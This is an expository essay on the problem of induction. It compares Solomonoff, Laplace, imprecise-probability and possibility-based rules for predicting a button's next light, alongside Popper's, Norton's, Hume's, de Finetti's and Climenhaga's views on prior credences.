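Oddly, the probability of an exception doesn't fall steadily. A program that prints a million 1s and then a 0 is shorter than one that prints 982,093 1s and then a 0, because a million is easier to describe. The newcomer should therefore think darkness very slightly more likely after exactly a million lights than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this, partly by arguing that simple numbers matter more often in a world full of structure. But that argument relies on experience of the world, which the newcomer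 lacks.

### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language the computer reads. Neth describes "gruesome" machines, named after Goodman's grue, on which a string that changes digit partway through has a shorter program than one that never changes. On such a machine, the newcomer could expect darkness at the eleventh press with great confidence. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any string, however complicated, some universal machine produces it from a one-digit program.

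Defenders reply that the choice of machine matters less as the record grows. A universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first reads a translating program. Program lengths on the two machines therefore differ by at most the length of the translator, and enough evidence will outweigh the difference. But the translator can be arbitrarily long. If it takes 100 binary digits, the relative weight of two hypotheses can differ between the machines by a factor of 2^100 or more, so eventual agreement is little help to a newcomer who has seen only ten presses.

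Another reply is to allow only natural machines, those without a built-in bias towards complicated strings. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest testing whether a short program on an agreed reference machine can translate for the machine in question. They admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. This may not matter much for people who share a computing tradition, but the newcomer has none. It would need a reason to count in lights instead of in changes from light to darkness before it had a reason to prefer one machine.

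Neth adds that the reply from convergence conflicts with defenders' reply to another objection, which is that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly. Defenders answer that objection by recommending approximations that a computer can calculate, but these approximations do not always converge with one another. Defenders who use them therefore lose the guarantee of eventual agreement that the exact probabilities provide.

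### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that we cannot use favourable evidence to decide between laws. If two hypotheses both make the evidence certain, Bayes's theorem multiplies their credences by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. Popper called this result "shattering". Martin and colleagues revived the argument in 2026 to support their own method, which replaces probabilities with degrees of possibility.

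Martin and colleagues compare the hypothesis that all swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. If nobody looks outside Raleigh, no number of white swans can change the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities. Popper's example was Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation, which he thought fit the evidence available in 1917 equally well. For the button, the rivals are the law that the light always comes on and the rule that it comes on ten times and then never again. If the newcomer starts with a credence of 1/2 in each, both are still equally probable after ten lights, so the probability of an eleventh light is only 1/2.

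The mathematics is right, but a Bayesian can reply that this is how evidence should work. Both hypotheses predicted ten lights, so seeing them gives no reason to prefer either. Evidence does change the ranking of hypotheses that predict different things. If the newcomer gives the law a credence of 1/10 and the uniform prior 9/10, the two are equally probable after eight lights, and the law is more probable after the ninth. An eleventh press will distinguish the law from the rule of ten lights, and a trip outside Raleigh will distinguish the two hypotheses about swans.

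Favourable evidence can make a law more probable than all its rivals combined, even when it doesn't count against some of them individually. Suppose the newcomer gives the law a credence of 1/2 and divides the other half among rules under which the light comes on for exactly m presses and then never again. For each m from 0 upwards, the rule gets a fraction 1/((m+1)(m+2)) of that half, and these fractions add up to 1.

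| | Before the first press | After ten lights |
|---|---|---|
| Law against the rule of exactly ten lights | 132 to 1 | 132 to 1 |
| Law against all the rival rules together | 1 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Probability of light at the next press | 3/4 | 143/144 |

The first row shows Popper's point. The second row changes because ten lights eliminate every rule with a smaller m, and the surviving rules together had only 1/11 of the rivals' initial credence. The predictions in the last row match those of Haldane's rule, although no rule in this prior involves an unknown chance. The credences of all the rivals can add up to no more than 1, so most rivals must start with very little, and those that survive a long run had little initial credence between them.

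This reply works only if the newcomer didn't give one surviving rule a large share at the start. Rathmanner and Hutter rely on Solomonoff's prior to prevent that. A hypothesis built to fit complicated data has to contain a description of them, so it is long and gets a small weight. They compare such a hypothesis to the circles that astronomers kept adding to the Earth-centred model of the planets until Copernicus offered a simpler one. But the penalty depends on the language, and in a language with predicates like "grue", the rule of ten lights could be the shorter hypothesis. Popper is right that the ten lights themselves don't correct such a preference.

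Popper and David Miller made a further argument in 1983, which divides a hypothesis into a part that follows from the evidence and a part that goes beyond it. If the hypothesis is the law and the evidence is ten lights, they would take the second part to be the statement "either the law is true or the first ten presses do not all give a light". Under Haldane's prior, the probability of this statement falls from 21/22 before the presses to 11/12 after ten lights. Popper and Miller proved that the evidence never raises the probability of such a statement, and concluded that all support from evidence is deductive.

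I. J. Good, Richard Jeffrey and others disputed the conclusion, and we can see a likely reason in this example. The statement loses probability because the ten lights rule out one of the two ways it could have been true, which has little to do with whether the newcomer has learned about the future. A light at the eleventh press doesn't follow from the first ten, but under the same prior the ten lights raise its probability from 3/4 to 143/144.

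## Using a range of probabilities instead of one

Most of the priors discussed so far give the newcomer an exact probability for the first press, usually 1/2. Someone who has seen 500 heads in a thousand coin tosses also gives the next head a probability of 1/2, even though they have a lot of evidence and the newcomer has none. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, criticizes the standard Bayesian rules for giving 1/2 whenever successes and failures are equal, whether there have been no trials or a thousand.

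A related complaint is that a single number is too exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses the example of a forecast that the Earth will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. It is hard to see what evidence could make 0.75 the right credence and 0.75001 the wrong one.

### The same number with different responses to evidence

The standard reply is that the two people agree only about a single trial. If the coin tosser also began with a uniform prior, then after the thousand tosses they have a prior equivalent to 501 heads and 501 tails.

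| | Newcomer at the button | Tosser of the tested coin |
|---|---|---|
| Next trial succeeds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Next two trials both succeed | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Next trial, after one more success | 0.667 | 0.5005 |
| Next trial, after ten more successes | 0.917 | 0.505 |

Probabilities can distinguish ignorance from known even chances, since the two people already disagree about the next two trials before either sees anything new. But the newcomer's 1/3 for two lights is as exact as its 1/2 for one, and its uniform prior also makes it 99% sure that the chance of a light is below 0.99. Only the choice of prior supports these figures, whereas the coin tosser has a thousand tosses to support such exact ones.

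The reply also depends on the event being repeatable. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, considers the claim that Shakespeare's *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. If 20,000 word counts seem equally plausible, each gets a probability of 1/20,000. The claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film is also very improbable. Only the second claim would astonish us if we learned it was true, but Benétreau-Dupin thinks an orthodox Bayesian has to treat the two claims alike.

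A Bayesian can tell them apart by looking at the alternatives. Every other word count was just as improbable, whereas it was almost certain that somebody else wrote the screenplay. Benétreau-Dupin's further complaint, that a more ignorant reader ends up with stronger support for a theory, is harder to answer. Suppose a theory implies that the play has exactly 16,633 words, and a count confirms it. For a reader who had considered 20,000 lengths equally plausible, the odds on the theory, against having no idea of the length, rise by a factor of 20,000. For a reader who had considered 40,000 lengths equally plausible, they rise by a factor of 40,000.

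### Norton's argument against adding up

In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He blames the paradoxes of indifference on the assumption that degrees of belief must add up to 1. Many philosophers instead blame the principle of indifference, which Norton regards as almost a platitude.

Norton imagines someone awaiting a coded message about land and sea. There are two code books, and any number that stands for a statement in one stands for its negation in the other. If the recipient knows nothing about land or sea, learning that the other book is in use should not change how credible a number's message seems. So "sea" and "not sea" deserve the same degree of belief. Norton also assumes that a statement never deserves less belief than one that entails it.

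Applied to two presses of the button, these assumptions imply that four different statements deserve the same degree of belief. "Both presses give light" entails "the first press gives light", so the second statement deserves at least as much belief. It deserves exactly as much as its negation, "the first press is dark". That entails "the presses do not both give light", which therefore deserves at least as much belief. But this last statement is the negation of "both presses give light", so those two deserve the same degree, and the two statements between them must as well.

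Probabilities cannot work this way, because a statement and its negation would each get 1/2, and so would each of the four possible sequences of two presses, for a total of 2 instead of 1. Norton therefore gives up the rule that probabilities add, and assigns a single value, I, to every statement that logic leaves open. Norton later wrote that a widely spread prior gives each possibility a very low probability, which is also the right probability for one that the evidence counts strongly against.

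A Bayesian can answer that the newcomer isn't that ignorant. It knows that "both presses give light" covers one sequence and its negation covers three, which is a reason to treat them differently. In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton responds to such objections by removing more of the reasoner's knowledge, until it can't tell which list of possibilities is right. Such a reasoner is conceivable, but it hasn't yet decided what counts as a press or a light. The newcomer has, so it isn't completely ignorant in Norton's sense.

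The value I also gives the newcomer no rule for learning from ten lights. Norton would not see this as a fault. He argues that every rule of learning excludes some logically possible worlds, so only facts about a subject can justify using a rule in that subject. His position is consistent, but it leaves the newcomer with no expectation about the eleventh press.

Benétreau-Dupin keeps Bayes's theorem but replaces the single prior with a set of priors. The philosopher James Joyce compares such a set to a committee. Each member has a single credence in each statement and updates it by Bayes's theorem. The reasoner's opinions are those that all the members share. Benétreau-Dupin counts the committee as ignorant if, for every member with credence x in a statement, another has credence 1−x. This definition describes balance better than ignorance, because a committee whose only credences are 0.49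 and 0.51 satisfies it.

Norton finds sets of probabilities needlessly complicated, because the set of all priors gives a statement every probability from 0 to 1 instead of the single value I. But he has no objection to a representation of ignorance by the statistician Peter Walley that gives every open statement a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Norton accepts that this pair serves the same purpose as the value I.

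### Walley's model step by step

Walley wanted a reasoner to start with the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1 and still learn. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, explain why he chose that range. A reasoner who knows nothing should not favour one outcome over another, and the probability of a light should not depend on how finely someone divides the other outcomes. Walley proved that only this range meets both conditions.

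His imprecise Dirichlet model, published in 1996, starts by fixing the prior weight, v. The newcomer then admits every first-trial probability t strictly between 0 and 1. Each t corresponds to a beta prior with vt imaginary successes and v(1−t) imaginary failures. After s successes in n trials, that prior gives the next success a probability of

(s+vt)/(n+v)

As t runs from 0 to 1, this probability runs from

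s/(n+v) to (s+v)/(n+v)

At the lower end all the imaginary trials were failures, and at the upper end all were successes.

| Record | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presses | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 lights | 0.909 to 1 | 0.833 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 5 lights, 5 dark | 0.455 to 0.545 | 0.417 to 0.583 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 500 lights, 500 dark | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.495 to 0.505 |

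The ranges for no presses and for a thousand presses are very different, which removes the original objection. The width of the range is v/(n+v), so the first v presses halve it. With v = 2, Laplace's 11/12 is the midpoint of the range after ten lights. The upper end stays at 1 until the light first fails. If it fails on the eleventh press, the range becomes 10/13 to 12/13.

The range also doesn't depend on the list of outcomes. In an example from Walley that Bernard discusses, someone draws marbles from a bag and gets blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. Laplace's rule gives red a probability of 2/9 on the next draw if the list has three colours and 1/8 if it has ten. Walley's model with v = 2 gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8 for either list.

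The model gives little information about long runs. After ten lights, with v = 2, the probability of eleven more ranges from 0.24 to 1, and the lower end falls towards zero as the predicted run gets longer. Yet every prior in the set assigns the exceptionless law a probability of zero, as beta priors always do.

### Choosing the prior weight

According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested a value of v between 1 and 2. Bernard says the range should be wide enough to include the estimates from the usual priors but narrow enough to be useful. With two outcomes, v = 1 is enough to include Jeffreys's estimate and v = 2 is enough for Laplace's.

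Another argument for v = 1 comes from outside Bayesian statistics. In 1964 the statistician A. R. Thatcher compared Bayesian limits on future results with confidence limits, which statisticians calculate without a prior. He found that one prior matches the upper confidence limits and another matches the lower ones, but no single prior matches both. These two priors are the extremes of Walley's model with v = 1. Bernard favours v = 2 for long lists of outcomes but considers the question unsettled.

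Engineers have a practical reason to doubt v = 2. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concerns components that fail together. Some kinds of failure never appear in the records, and with v = 2 the estimates for those kinds fall too quickly towards zero. The paper proposes using a range of values for v as well.

The model still leaves a lot to judgement. Walley's newcomer starts with no opinion about the probability of a light, but the choice of v determines how quickly it forms one. With v = 10, the newcomer would still be unsure after ten lights whether the next light is more likely than not.

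### Why admitting every prior prevents learning

If the newcomer avoids this choice by admitting every value of v, the range of probabilities never narrows. Suppose one member of the committee starts with one imaginary light and b imaginary dark presses. After ten real lights, its probability for another is 11/(11+b), which is about 0.52 if b is 10, about 0.01 if b is 1,000, and about one in 90,000 if b is a million. For any number of real lights, some member started with so many imaginary dark presses that the real lights hardly matter. Others started with as many imaginary lights, so the range stays at 0 to 1.

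Philosophers call this belief inertia. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) cites a proof by Gong and Meng that no data can change the set of all priors. According to *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021), Walley saw this as a natural consequence of starting with no opinion, while the philosopher Susanna Rinard denies that such a state of mind is possible. The same paper proposes weighting the committee members by how well they predict. This would let the newcomer learn, but the weights need starting values too, so the problem of choosing a prior seems to recur with the weights.

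Inertia is most damaging to people who adopted ranges to follow the evidence alone. If the newcomer may exclude a prior only when evidence counts against it, it has to start with all of them. Vallinder presses this objection in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, and *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* notes that the ways of escaping inertia seem to conflict with following the evidence in other ways. Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise credences does not suffer from inertia. Walley's model does avoid it, but the newcomer still needs a reason to exclude the priors that would stop it from learning.

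Another of Walley's proposals, from 2002, fixes most of the prior and lets the rest vary freely. Suppose 90% of the newcomer's credence follows the uniform prior and the other 10% can follow any prior. After ten lights, the probability of another light lies between about 0.90 and 0.96. Before the first press, the probability of a light lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so this newcomer learns by starting with nearly the same opinion as Laplace.

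Fixing v commits the newcomer to opinions about how the presses are related. With v = 2, the probability that the first two presses give different results is 2 × 2/3 × t(1−t), which is at most 1/3 for any t. A newcomer who claims to know nothing about the button is therefore willing to give odds of 2 to 1 that the first two presses will match. Piatti and Walley call this state near-ignorance, because the newcomer has no opinion about the next press but has opinions about combinations of presses.

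Piatti and colleagues found a more serious weakness. Suppose the newcomer's eyes mistake darkness for light, or light for darkness, once in a million presses. The range then stays at 0 to 1 whatever the newcomer sees, even with v fixed. A single light seen with perfect eyesight would prove that the chance of a light isn't zero, so every prior would have to change. But if this newcomer sees ten lights, all of them might be mistakes. That is extremely improbable, but some priors in the set are so concentrated near zero that it is still the more likely explanation under them.

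With a single prior, such a small risk of error would make almost no difference. The newcomer can avoid the problem by starting with a range of 0.01 to 0.99 instead of 0 to 1. With v = 2, ten lights then give a range of 0.835 to 0.998, which rare mistakes hardly affect. But this gives up the full range that was supposed to represent ignorance, and the newcomer has no evidence for stopping at 0.01.

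### Measuring what remains possible

Martin and colleagues also start with a range of 0 to 1 for every hypothesis about p. They then give each value of p a degree of possibility based on how well the record fits that value, instead of using Bayes's theorem to narrow the range.

They measure how well a given p fits the record by dividing the record's probability under that p by its probability under the best-fitting value of p. For ten lights in ten presses, the best fit is p = 1, which gives the record a probability of 1, so the ratio for p = 1/2 is 1/1024. The possibility of p is the probability, if p were the true chance, of getting a result that fits p no better than the actual one does. For p = 1/2, only ten lights and ten dark presses fit that badly, so its possibility is 2/1024, or about 0.002.

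For p = 0.733, ten lights have a probability of about 0.045. Totals of three lights or fewer fit even worse and add about 0.005, so the possibility of 0.733 is 0.05. Values below 0.733 have lower possibilities. The method's 95% set contains every value with a possibility above 0.05, so for ten lights in ten it runs from 0.733 to 1.

Whatever the true chance is, the probability that it will receive a possibility of 0.05 or less is at most 0.05, and the same holds for any other threshold. If many newcomers used the method on buttons with constant chances, and each kept the set of values with a possibility above 0.05, at least 95% of their sets would be expected to contain the true chance. This guarantee needs no prior, which is an advantage over the Bayesian rules. But it concerns how often the method succeeds, and a newcomer with one button cannot convert it into a credence about that button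 without further assumptions.

A hypothesis that covers several values of p is as possible as the most possible of them. After ten lights, "p is between 0.7 and 0.9" has a possibility of about 0.42. The support for a hypothesis is 1 minus the possibility of its negation, so the support for "p is greater than 1/2" rises from 0 to about 0.998. The exceptionless law, p = 1, has a possibility of 1, but so does every value above about 0.963, so the law has no support. This seems a fair description of what ten lights show, but the law's support would still be 0 after a thousand.

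The possibilities, like Jeffreys's prior, depend on when the newcomer planned to stop pressing, because the method also counts results that did not occur. Martin and colleagues argue that this is necessary for judging how reliable a method is.

Martin and colleagues estimate p as the single number with the lowest expected squared error in the worst case that the possibilities allow. For unbroken runs of successes, their estimate generally lies between Laplace's and Jeffreys's. After two successes it equals Laplace's 3/4, and after ten it lies between Laplace's 0.917 and Jeffreys's 0.955. They consider it better because it requires no prior. But before the first press every value of p is fully possible, so the newcomer's estimate is again 1/2, this time because the method treats errors in both directions as equally bad.

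### Acting on a range

Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the eleventh press gives a light, and the newcomer uses Walley's model with v = 2. After ten lights, the newcomer's probability of another ranges from 0.833 to 1. At a price of 80p, the ticket has an expected gain of between 3p and 20p, so buying it is favourable under every prior in the set. At 90p, the expected result ranges from a loss of 7p to a gain of 10p, so whether buying is favourable depends on the prior.

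Benétreau-Dupin lists several rules for such cases. Someone who judges each option by its lowest expected value will refuse the ticket at 90p, and someone who judges by the highest will buy it. A more permissive rule allows any choice that is best under at least one prior, so it allows either buying or refusing. Laplace's newcomer doesn't need these rules, because it will buy at any price below about 91.7p.

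A cautious newcomer can miss a certain profit when the range is wide. Before the first press, somebody offers it a ticket for 1p that pays £1 for a light. The newcomer declines, because the lowest expected value of buying is a loss of 1p. It then declines a 1p ticket that pays £1 for darkness, for the same reason. Together the tickets would have cost 2p and were certain to pay £1. A newcomer with a single probability would have bought at least one, because light and darkness cannot both have a probability below 1/2. The cautious newcomer can avoid the mistake by judging the two offers together, but only if it knows the second is coming.

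A range is more useful when it shows whether a decision depends on the prior. In the drug example, 1,000 patients have used the drug without a death, and another million people are about to take it. With v = 2, the expected number of deaths lies between zero and about 2,000. If the drug would save 5,000 lives, approving it is better under every prior in the set. If it would save 1,500, the answer depends on the prior, and the regulator has to decide how cautious to be or wait for data from more patients.

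## Whether a reasoner without experience can justify a starting point

Every rule for the button, including those that give a range instead of a single number, requires the newcomer to assume something before the first press. Observation can't support that assumption, because the newcomer hasn't observed anything yet. David Hume argued in 1740 that reasoning can't support it either.

### Hume's Adam

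In *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, his summary of the *Treatise*, Hume imagines a man such as Adam, "created in the full vigour of understanding, without experience". Adam watches one billiard ball roll towards another. However well he reasons, he can't work out that the second ball will move. A strict proof would make every other outcome inconceivable, and Adam can conceive of anything happening after the collision.

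Once Adam has seen enough collisions, he will expect the second ball to move. That expectation depends on supposing that the future will resemble the past. Adam can't prove this, since he can imagine nature changing its course. Hume adds that Adam couldn't even show it "by any probable arguments". In a probable argument, we infer what is likely to happen from what has happened. This already assumes the resemblance, so using such an argument to establish it would be circular. Hume concludes that we form the expectation through custom, and that reason alone would never lead us to it.

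Bayes may have been trying to answer Hume. Zabell points out that Hume restated his argument in 1748, and that in 1749 the philosopher David Hartley mentioned an "ingenious friend" who had solved the problem of reasoning from results back to causes. One of Bayes's notebooks contains a proof of a rule from his essay, between entries dated July 1746 and December 1749. The dates fit this explanation well, but they don't prove that Hume prompted the work.

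### What the uniform prior assumes

Laplace's rule looks like the argument that Hume thought impossible, because it starts without observations and uses mathematics to reach the conclusion that ten lights make an eleventh probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* discusses whether everything in the calculation is independent of experience. The rules of probability plausibly are, but the calculation also assumes that the trials share one unknown chance, and it needs a prior over the values of that chance.

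The uniform prior assumes that the future will probably resemble the past. Before the first press, it gives a probability of 2/3 that the second press will match the first. It gives eleven lights in a row a probability of 1/12, and ten lights followed by darkness 1/132. So before seeing any run, the newcomer thinks a run of ten lights is eleven times as likely to continue as to break. This is a numerical version of the resemblance between past and future that Adam couldn't prove. A newcomer who treats all sequences as equally likely doesn't assume this resemblance, so it never learns from earlier presses.

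Huemer's defence of the uniform prior depends on the claim that chances explain results, which Hume's followers deny. According to the encyclopedia entry, philosophers have largely given up looking for an argument that fixes the prior without experience. The entry suggests that the prior may be where assumptions about the world enter the calculation.

The American philosopher Donald Williams tried to do without a prior in 1947. Whatever share of a million presses produce a light, most large samples of those presses have nearly the same share. Williams inferred that any sample we observe probably matches the whole. The premise is a matter of arithmetic, but he mistook the share of samples that match for the probability that a particular sample matches, given what it contains. Suppose that one machine in a million always lights and the others light half the time. If a machine picked at random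 lights ten times in a row, it is an ordinary one about 977 times out of 978, and the sample doesn't match the whole. A long enough run would make the unusual machine more likely, unless such machines were rarer still. We therefore need a prior probability for each kind of machine to judge whether the sample is likely to match.

Other philosophers argue that a law is the best explanation of an unbroken run. But a law that held only for the first ten presses would also explain ten lights. John Foster replied that a law restricted to one period is "more mysterious" than one without such a limit. Many people would agree, but Adam has no experience from which to judge how mysterious nature is.

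### A coherent rule that learns backwards

Suppose a second newcomer exchanges successes and failures in Laplace's formula. After s lights in n presses, its probability of another light is

(n−s+1)/(n+2)

After n lights in a row this is 1/(n+2), so each light makes the next one seem less likely.

| | Laplace's rule | Backwards rule |
|---|---|---|
| First press | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After one light | 2/3 | 1/3 |
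| After ten lights | 11/12 | 1/12 |
| After ten dark presses | 1/12 | 11/12 |
| Ten lights in a row, before the first press | 1/11 | 1/39,916,800 |

The backwards newcomer's credences are consistent. Philosophers often test credences for consistency by asking whether a bettor could exploit them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. They will pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for one that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so they lose $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against the backwards newcomer, because its credences obey the laws of probability.

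The backwards rule is correct for some urns. Suppose an urn starts with one white ball and one black, and after each draw someone returns the ball and adds one of the opposite colour. After ten white draws, the urn holds one white ball and eleven black ones. If the added ball always had the same colour as the one drawn, Laplace's rule would be correct instead.

The backwards rule does violate exchangeability, because it gives light, light, darkness a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/8 but light, darkness, light a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Anyone who thinks the order of the presses is irrelevant therefore can't use the rule. But the backwards newcomer doesn't think the order is irrelevant, and it would be right about the urn just described.

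Its mistakes don't correct it either. During a run of ten lights, it expects darkness at every press from the second to the tenth, and is wrong all nine times. Suppose it treats its own predictions as trials. After nine failures in nine trials, the backwards rule gives a probability of 10/11 that its next prediction will be right. Laplace's newcomer has been right nine times out of nine, and Laplace's rule also gives a probability of 10/11 that its next prediction will be right. Each newcomer can use its own rule to defend that rule, so neither can appeal to its record without arguing in Hume's circle.

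The backwards newcomer gave Laplace's rule no credence, but even a little would have made a difference. If a newcomer started with a credence of 1/1,000 in Laplace's rule and the rest in the backwards rule, ten lights would lead it to favour Laplace's by about 3,600 to 1. Eagle (2023) notes in *Probability and Inductive Logic* that suitable priors can likewise justify a preference for biased evidence or unrepresentative samples. Consistency alone doesn't exclude any of these priors.

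### De Finetti's answer

De Finetti's answer to Hume concerns people who judge trials exchangeable. By his theorem, they must learn from a long record unless they ruled out the observed share of successes in advance. He didn't try to prove that the backwards newcomer is irrational. On his view, we can ask only for consistency with our own judgements, so we don't have to prove that nature is uniform or find the one correct prior.

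Zabell calls this a "coherence explanation of induction" and stresses that it isn't a formula. It determines which way we should revise our expectations, but how quickly we do so may vary from person to person. He thinks a critic can attack it in only two ways. One is to question whether probable beliefs have numerical strengths or change as the theory requires. The other is to object that Hume's problem is badly posed, because it doesn't specify how the future is supposed to resemble the past.

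But a critic can also reply that the backwards newcomer, like the raven-watcher in Schwarz's objection, doesn't judge the trials exchangeable, and that de Finetti gives it no reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on induction describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalize Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. If so, de Finetti made Adam's assumption precise but gave him no grounds for it.

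The philosopher Colin Howson accepts this limit and compares probability with deductive logic. A valid deduction establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true, and nobody faults logic for not supplying them. Similarly, inductive reasoning is sound if it starts from suitable prior credences. This seems the right account of what probability theory can do, but it leaves open Hume's question, which was about the premises.

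### Induction as an extension of logic

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, makes the stronger claim that consistency dissolves Hume's problem. Costa follows Jaynes in treating probability as deductive logic extended to incomplete information. This approach requires that plausibility be a number, that different valid ways of reaching a conclusion give the same number, and that reasoning with complete information reduce to ordinary true-or-false logic. The rules of probability follow from these requirements, and Bayes's theorem follows from the rules. A reasoner who uses them works from the information it has and doesn't have to assert that nature is regular. If the sun fails to rise, the reasoner will use the same theorem to lower its expectations.

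Costa's criticisms of other approaches are often persuasive. Under one recent proposal, a reasoner who has seen any unbroken run of sunrises should be fully confident that the sun will always rise, and should drop that confidence to zero after the first failure. Costa objects that this is a policy for accepting a hypothesis and gives no reason to believe the hypothesis is true. Costa also says that reserving a share of the initial probability for exceptionless laws, as Jeffreys did, "solves the arithmetic but not the logic", because the data can't determine how large the share should be.

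But the data can't determine the uniform prior either, and Costa uses that prior for the sunrise. The paper presents (n+1)/(n+2) as the assignment that maximizes coherence, although the backwards newcomer's 1/(n+2) is just as coherent. To choose a prior, Costa adds the principle of maximum entropy, under which we should adopt the most evenly spread distribution that fits what we know. As with the principle of indifference, the result depends on what we spread credence over. Equal credences over the eight sequences of three presses have an entropy of 3 bits, while the credences given by Laplace's rule have about 2.79. Maximizing entropy over sequences therefore leads to the credences of the newcomer who never learns.

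Costa also argues that consistent reasoners tend to approach the truth in the long run under "broad conditions of regularity", but Hume's Adam can't show that those conditions hold. The paper explains well how to revise expectations, but Hume's problem was where the first ones should come from.

### What an initial credence function describes

An initial credence function is the complete set of credences of a reasoner without experience. Carnap discussed the idea in 1962, imagining an agent who has yet to receive its first datum. If the agent always updates by Bayes's theorem, its initial credences and its data determine all its later credences. Asking which beliefs are reasonable then becomes asking which initial credences are reasonable. Carnap also connected these initial credences with what he called credibility, a lasting disposition to form beliefs in response to evidence.

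David Lewis called a reasoner without experience a "superbaby", a term that *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* also uses. Lewis needed the idea to state the principle that credences should match known chances. That principle can fail for someone with more evidence, because a person who has already seen the light come on should be certain that it did, whatever the chance was. Lewis avoided some of these complications by applying the principle to initial credences.

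Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, examines a rule that uses such a function, which he calls an ur-prior, throughout a person's life. The person's credences should always equal the ur-prior updated on all the evidence they now have. One advantage of this rule is that it corrects past mistakes. Suppose the newcomer sees ten lights but miscounts and updates as if it had seen five lights and five dark presses. The eleventh press then gives a light. If the newcomer updates from its mistaken credences, its probability that the next press gives a light is 7/13. If it instead updates the uniform prior on all eleven lights, the probability is 12/13.

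The state in which a real person began is a poor candidate for an ur-prior, because a newborn has no credences about billiard balls or uranium. And even if someone had begun with the backwards rule, that wouldn't be a reason to go on using it.

We could instead treat the starting point as an idealization, the credences a person ought to have if they had no evidence. No such person needs to have existed. But we would still have to say what they ought to believe, and Hume thought we couldn't.

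Meacham finds it more promising to treat ur-priors as evidential standards, which describe how strongly someone takes any body of evidence to support any conclusion. People can have such standards without ever having lacked evidence. The 1/2 for the first press then describes part of how someone weighs lights against dark presses, and nobody need ever have held it as a belief. This fits how adults use Laplace's rule, since they apply it to an unfamiliar event after a lifetime of experience. But the backwards newcomer has evidential standards too, so we still need a reason to prefer one set of standards to another.

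### Support that nobody has to believe

Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, argues that the epistemic probability of A given B is the degree to which B supports A, rather than a credence, even an ideal one. Someone with B as their evidence ought to be confident in A to that degree, but the degree doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs.

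In Climenhaga's first case, Clark draws a white ball from an urn of three balls and puts it back. He learns only afterwards that a coin toss selected the urn from two candidates, one with a single white ball and one with two. He multiplies 1/2 by 1/3 for the first urn and 1/2 by 2/3 for the second, and correctly concludes that their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Yet the 1/3 he used for drawing white from the first urn was never his credence, because before the draw he hadn't thought of the two urns, and after it he was certain that the ball was white.

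One might reply that 1/3 is the credence Clark should have had at the beginning of his life, had he considered the matter. So Climenhaga introduces Ernest, who was put in an urn at birth and pulled out holding a white ball before he had any credences. When Ernest later learns how the coin toss selected the urn, he should reason as Clark did. But Ernest has been certain of the white ball for as long as he has had credences.

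Climenhaga's last case challenges the proposal that the probabilities are the credences of an ideal reasoner standing in for Ernest. Conrad learns that a draw from one of the two urns decided whether the universe would contain conscious life, with white meaning that it would. He should also give the urn with one white ball a probability of 1/3. But an ideal reasoner would know that it was conscious, so it could never have been uncertain whether consciousness existed. Defenders of the proposal can imagine a reasoner who has ideal credences but no evidence even about itself. Climenhaga replies that having some thoughts may require evidence. For instance, perhaps nobody can have the concept of consciousness without being aware of their own.

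The cases of Clark and Ernest are strong evidence that these probabilities are not the credences that anyone had, or should have had, at a particular time. Conrad's case is more disputed, because some philosophers deny that our own consciousness can count as evidence in this way. If Climenhaga is right, ten lights could support an eleventh to degree 11/12 even if no reasoner has ever been without experience.

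But in all three cases, the contents of the urns determine how strongly each hypothesis predicts the evidence, and we have no such information about the button. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey raised this difficulty against Keynes in 1926. He could find only about four simple logical relations between the propositions "a is red" and "b is red", and none was a degree of support. Climenhaga answers that degrees of support may exist without being logical relations in Ramsey's sense, and leaves open whether each has a single value. So we can't use the theory to decide whether one light supports a second to degree 2/3, as Laplace's rule implies, or 1/3, as the backwards rule does.

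### What a reasoner needs before it can ask

A reasoner must already have the concept of a light to ask about the next one. This is a problem for Adam on Hume's own theory, which holds that we can't think of anything we haven't first perceived or felt. An Adam with no experience couldn't wonder about billiard balls. The Adam of the example can see the balls and knows what motion is, but he hasn't seen what happens when they collide.

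This narrows the idea of a reasoner without experience, and it is a reason not to treat such a reasoner as a completely blank mind whose credences come from ignorance alone. It doesn't weaken Hume's argument, which assumes only that the reasoner doesn't know how events follow one another.

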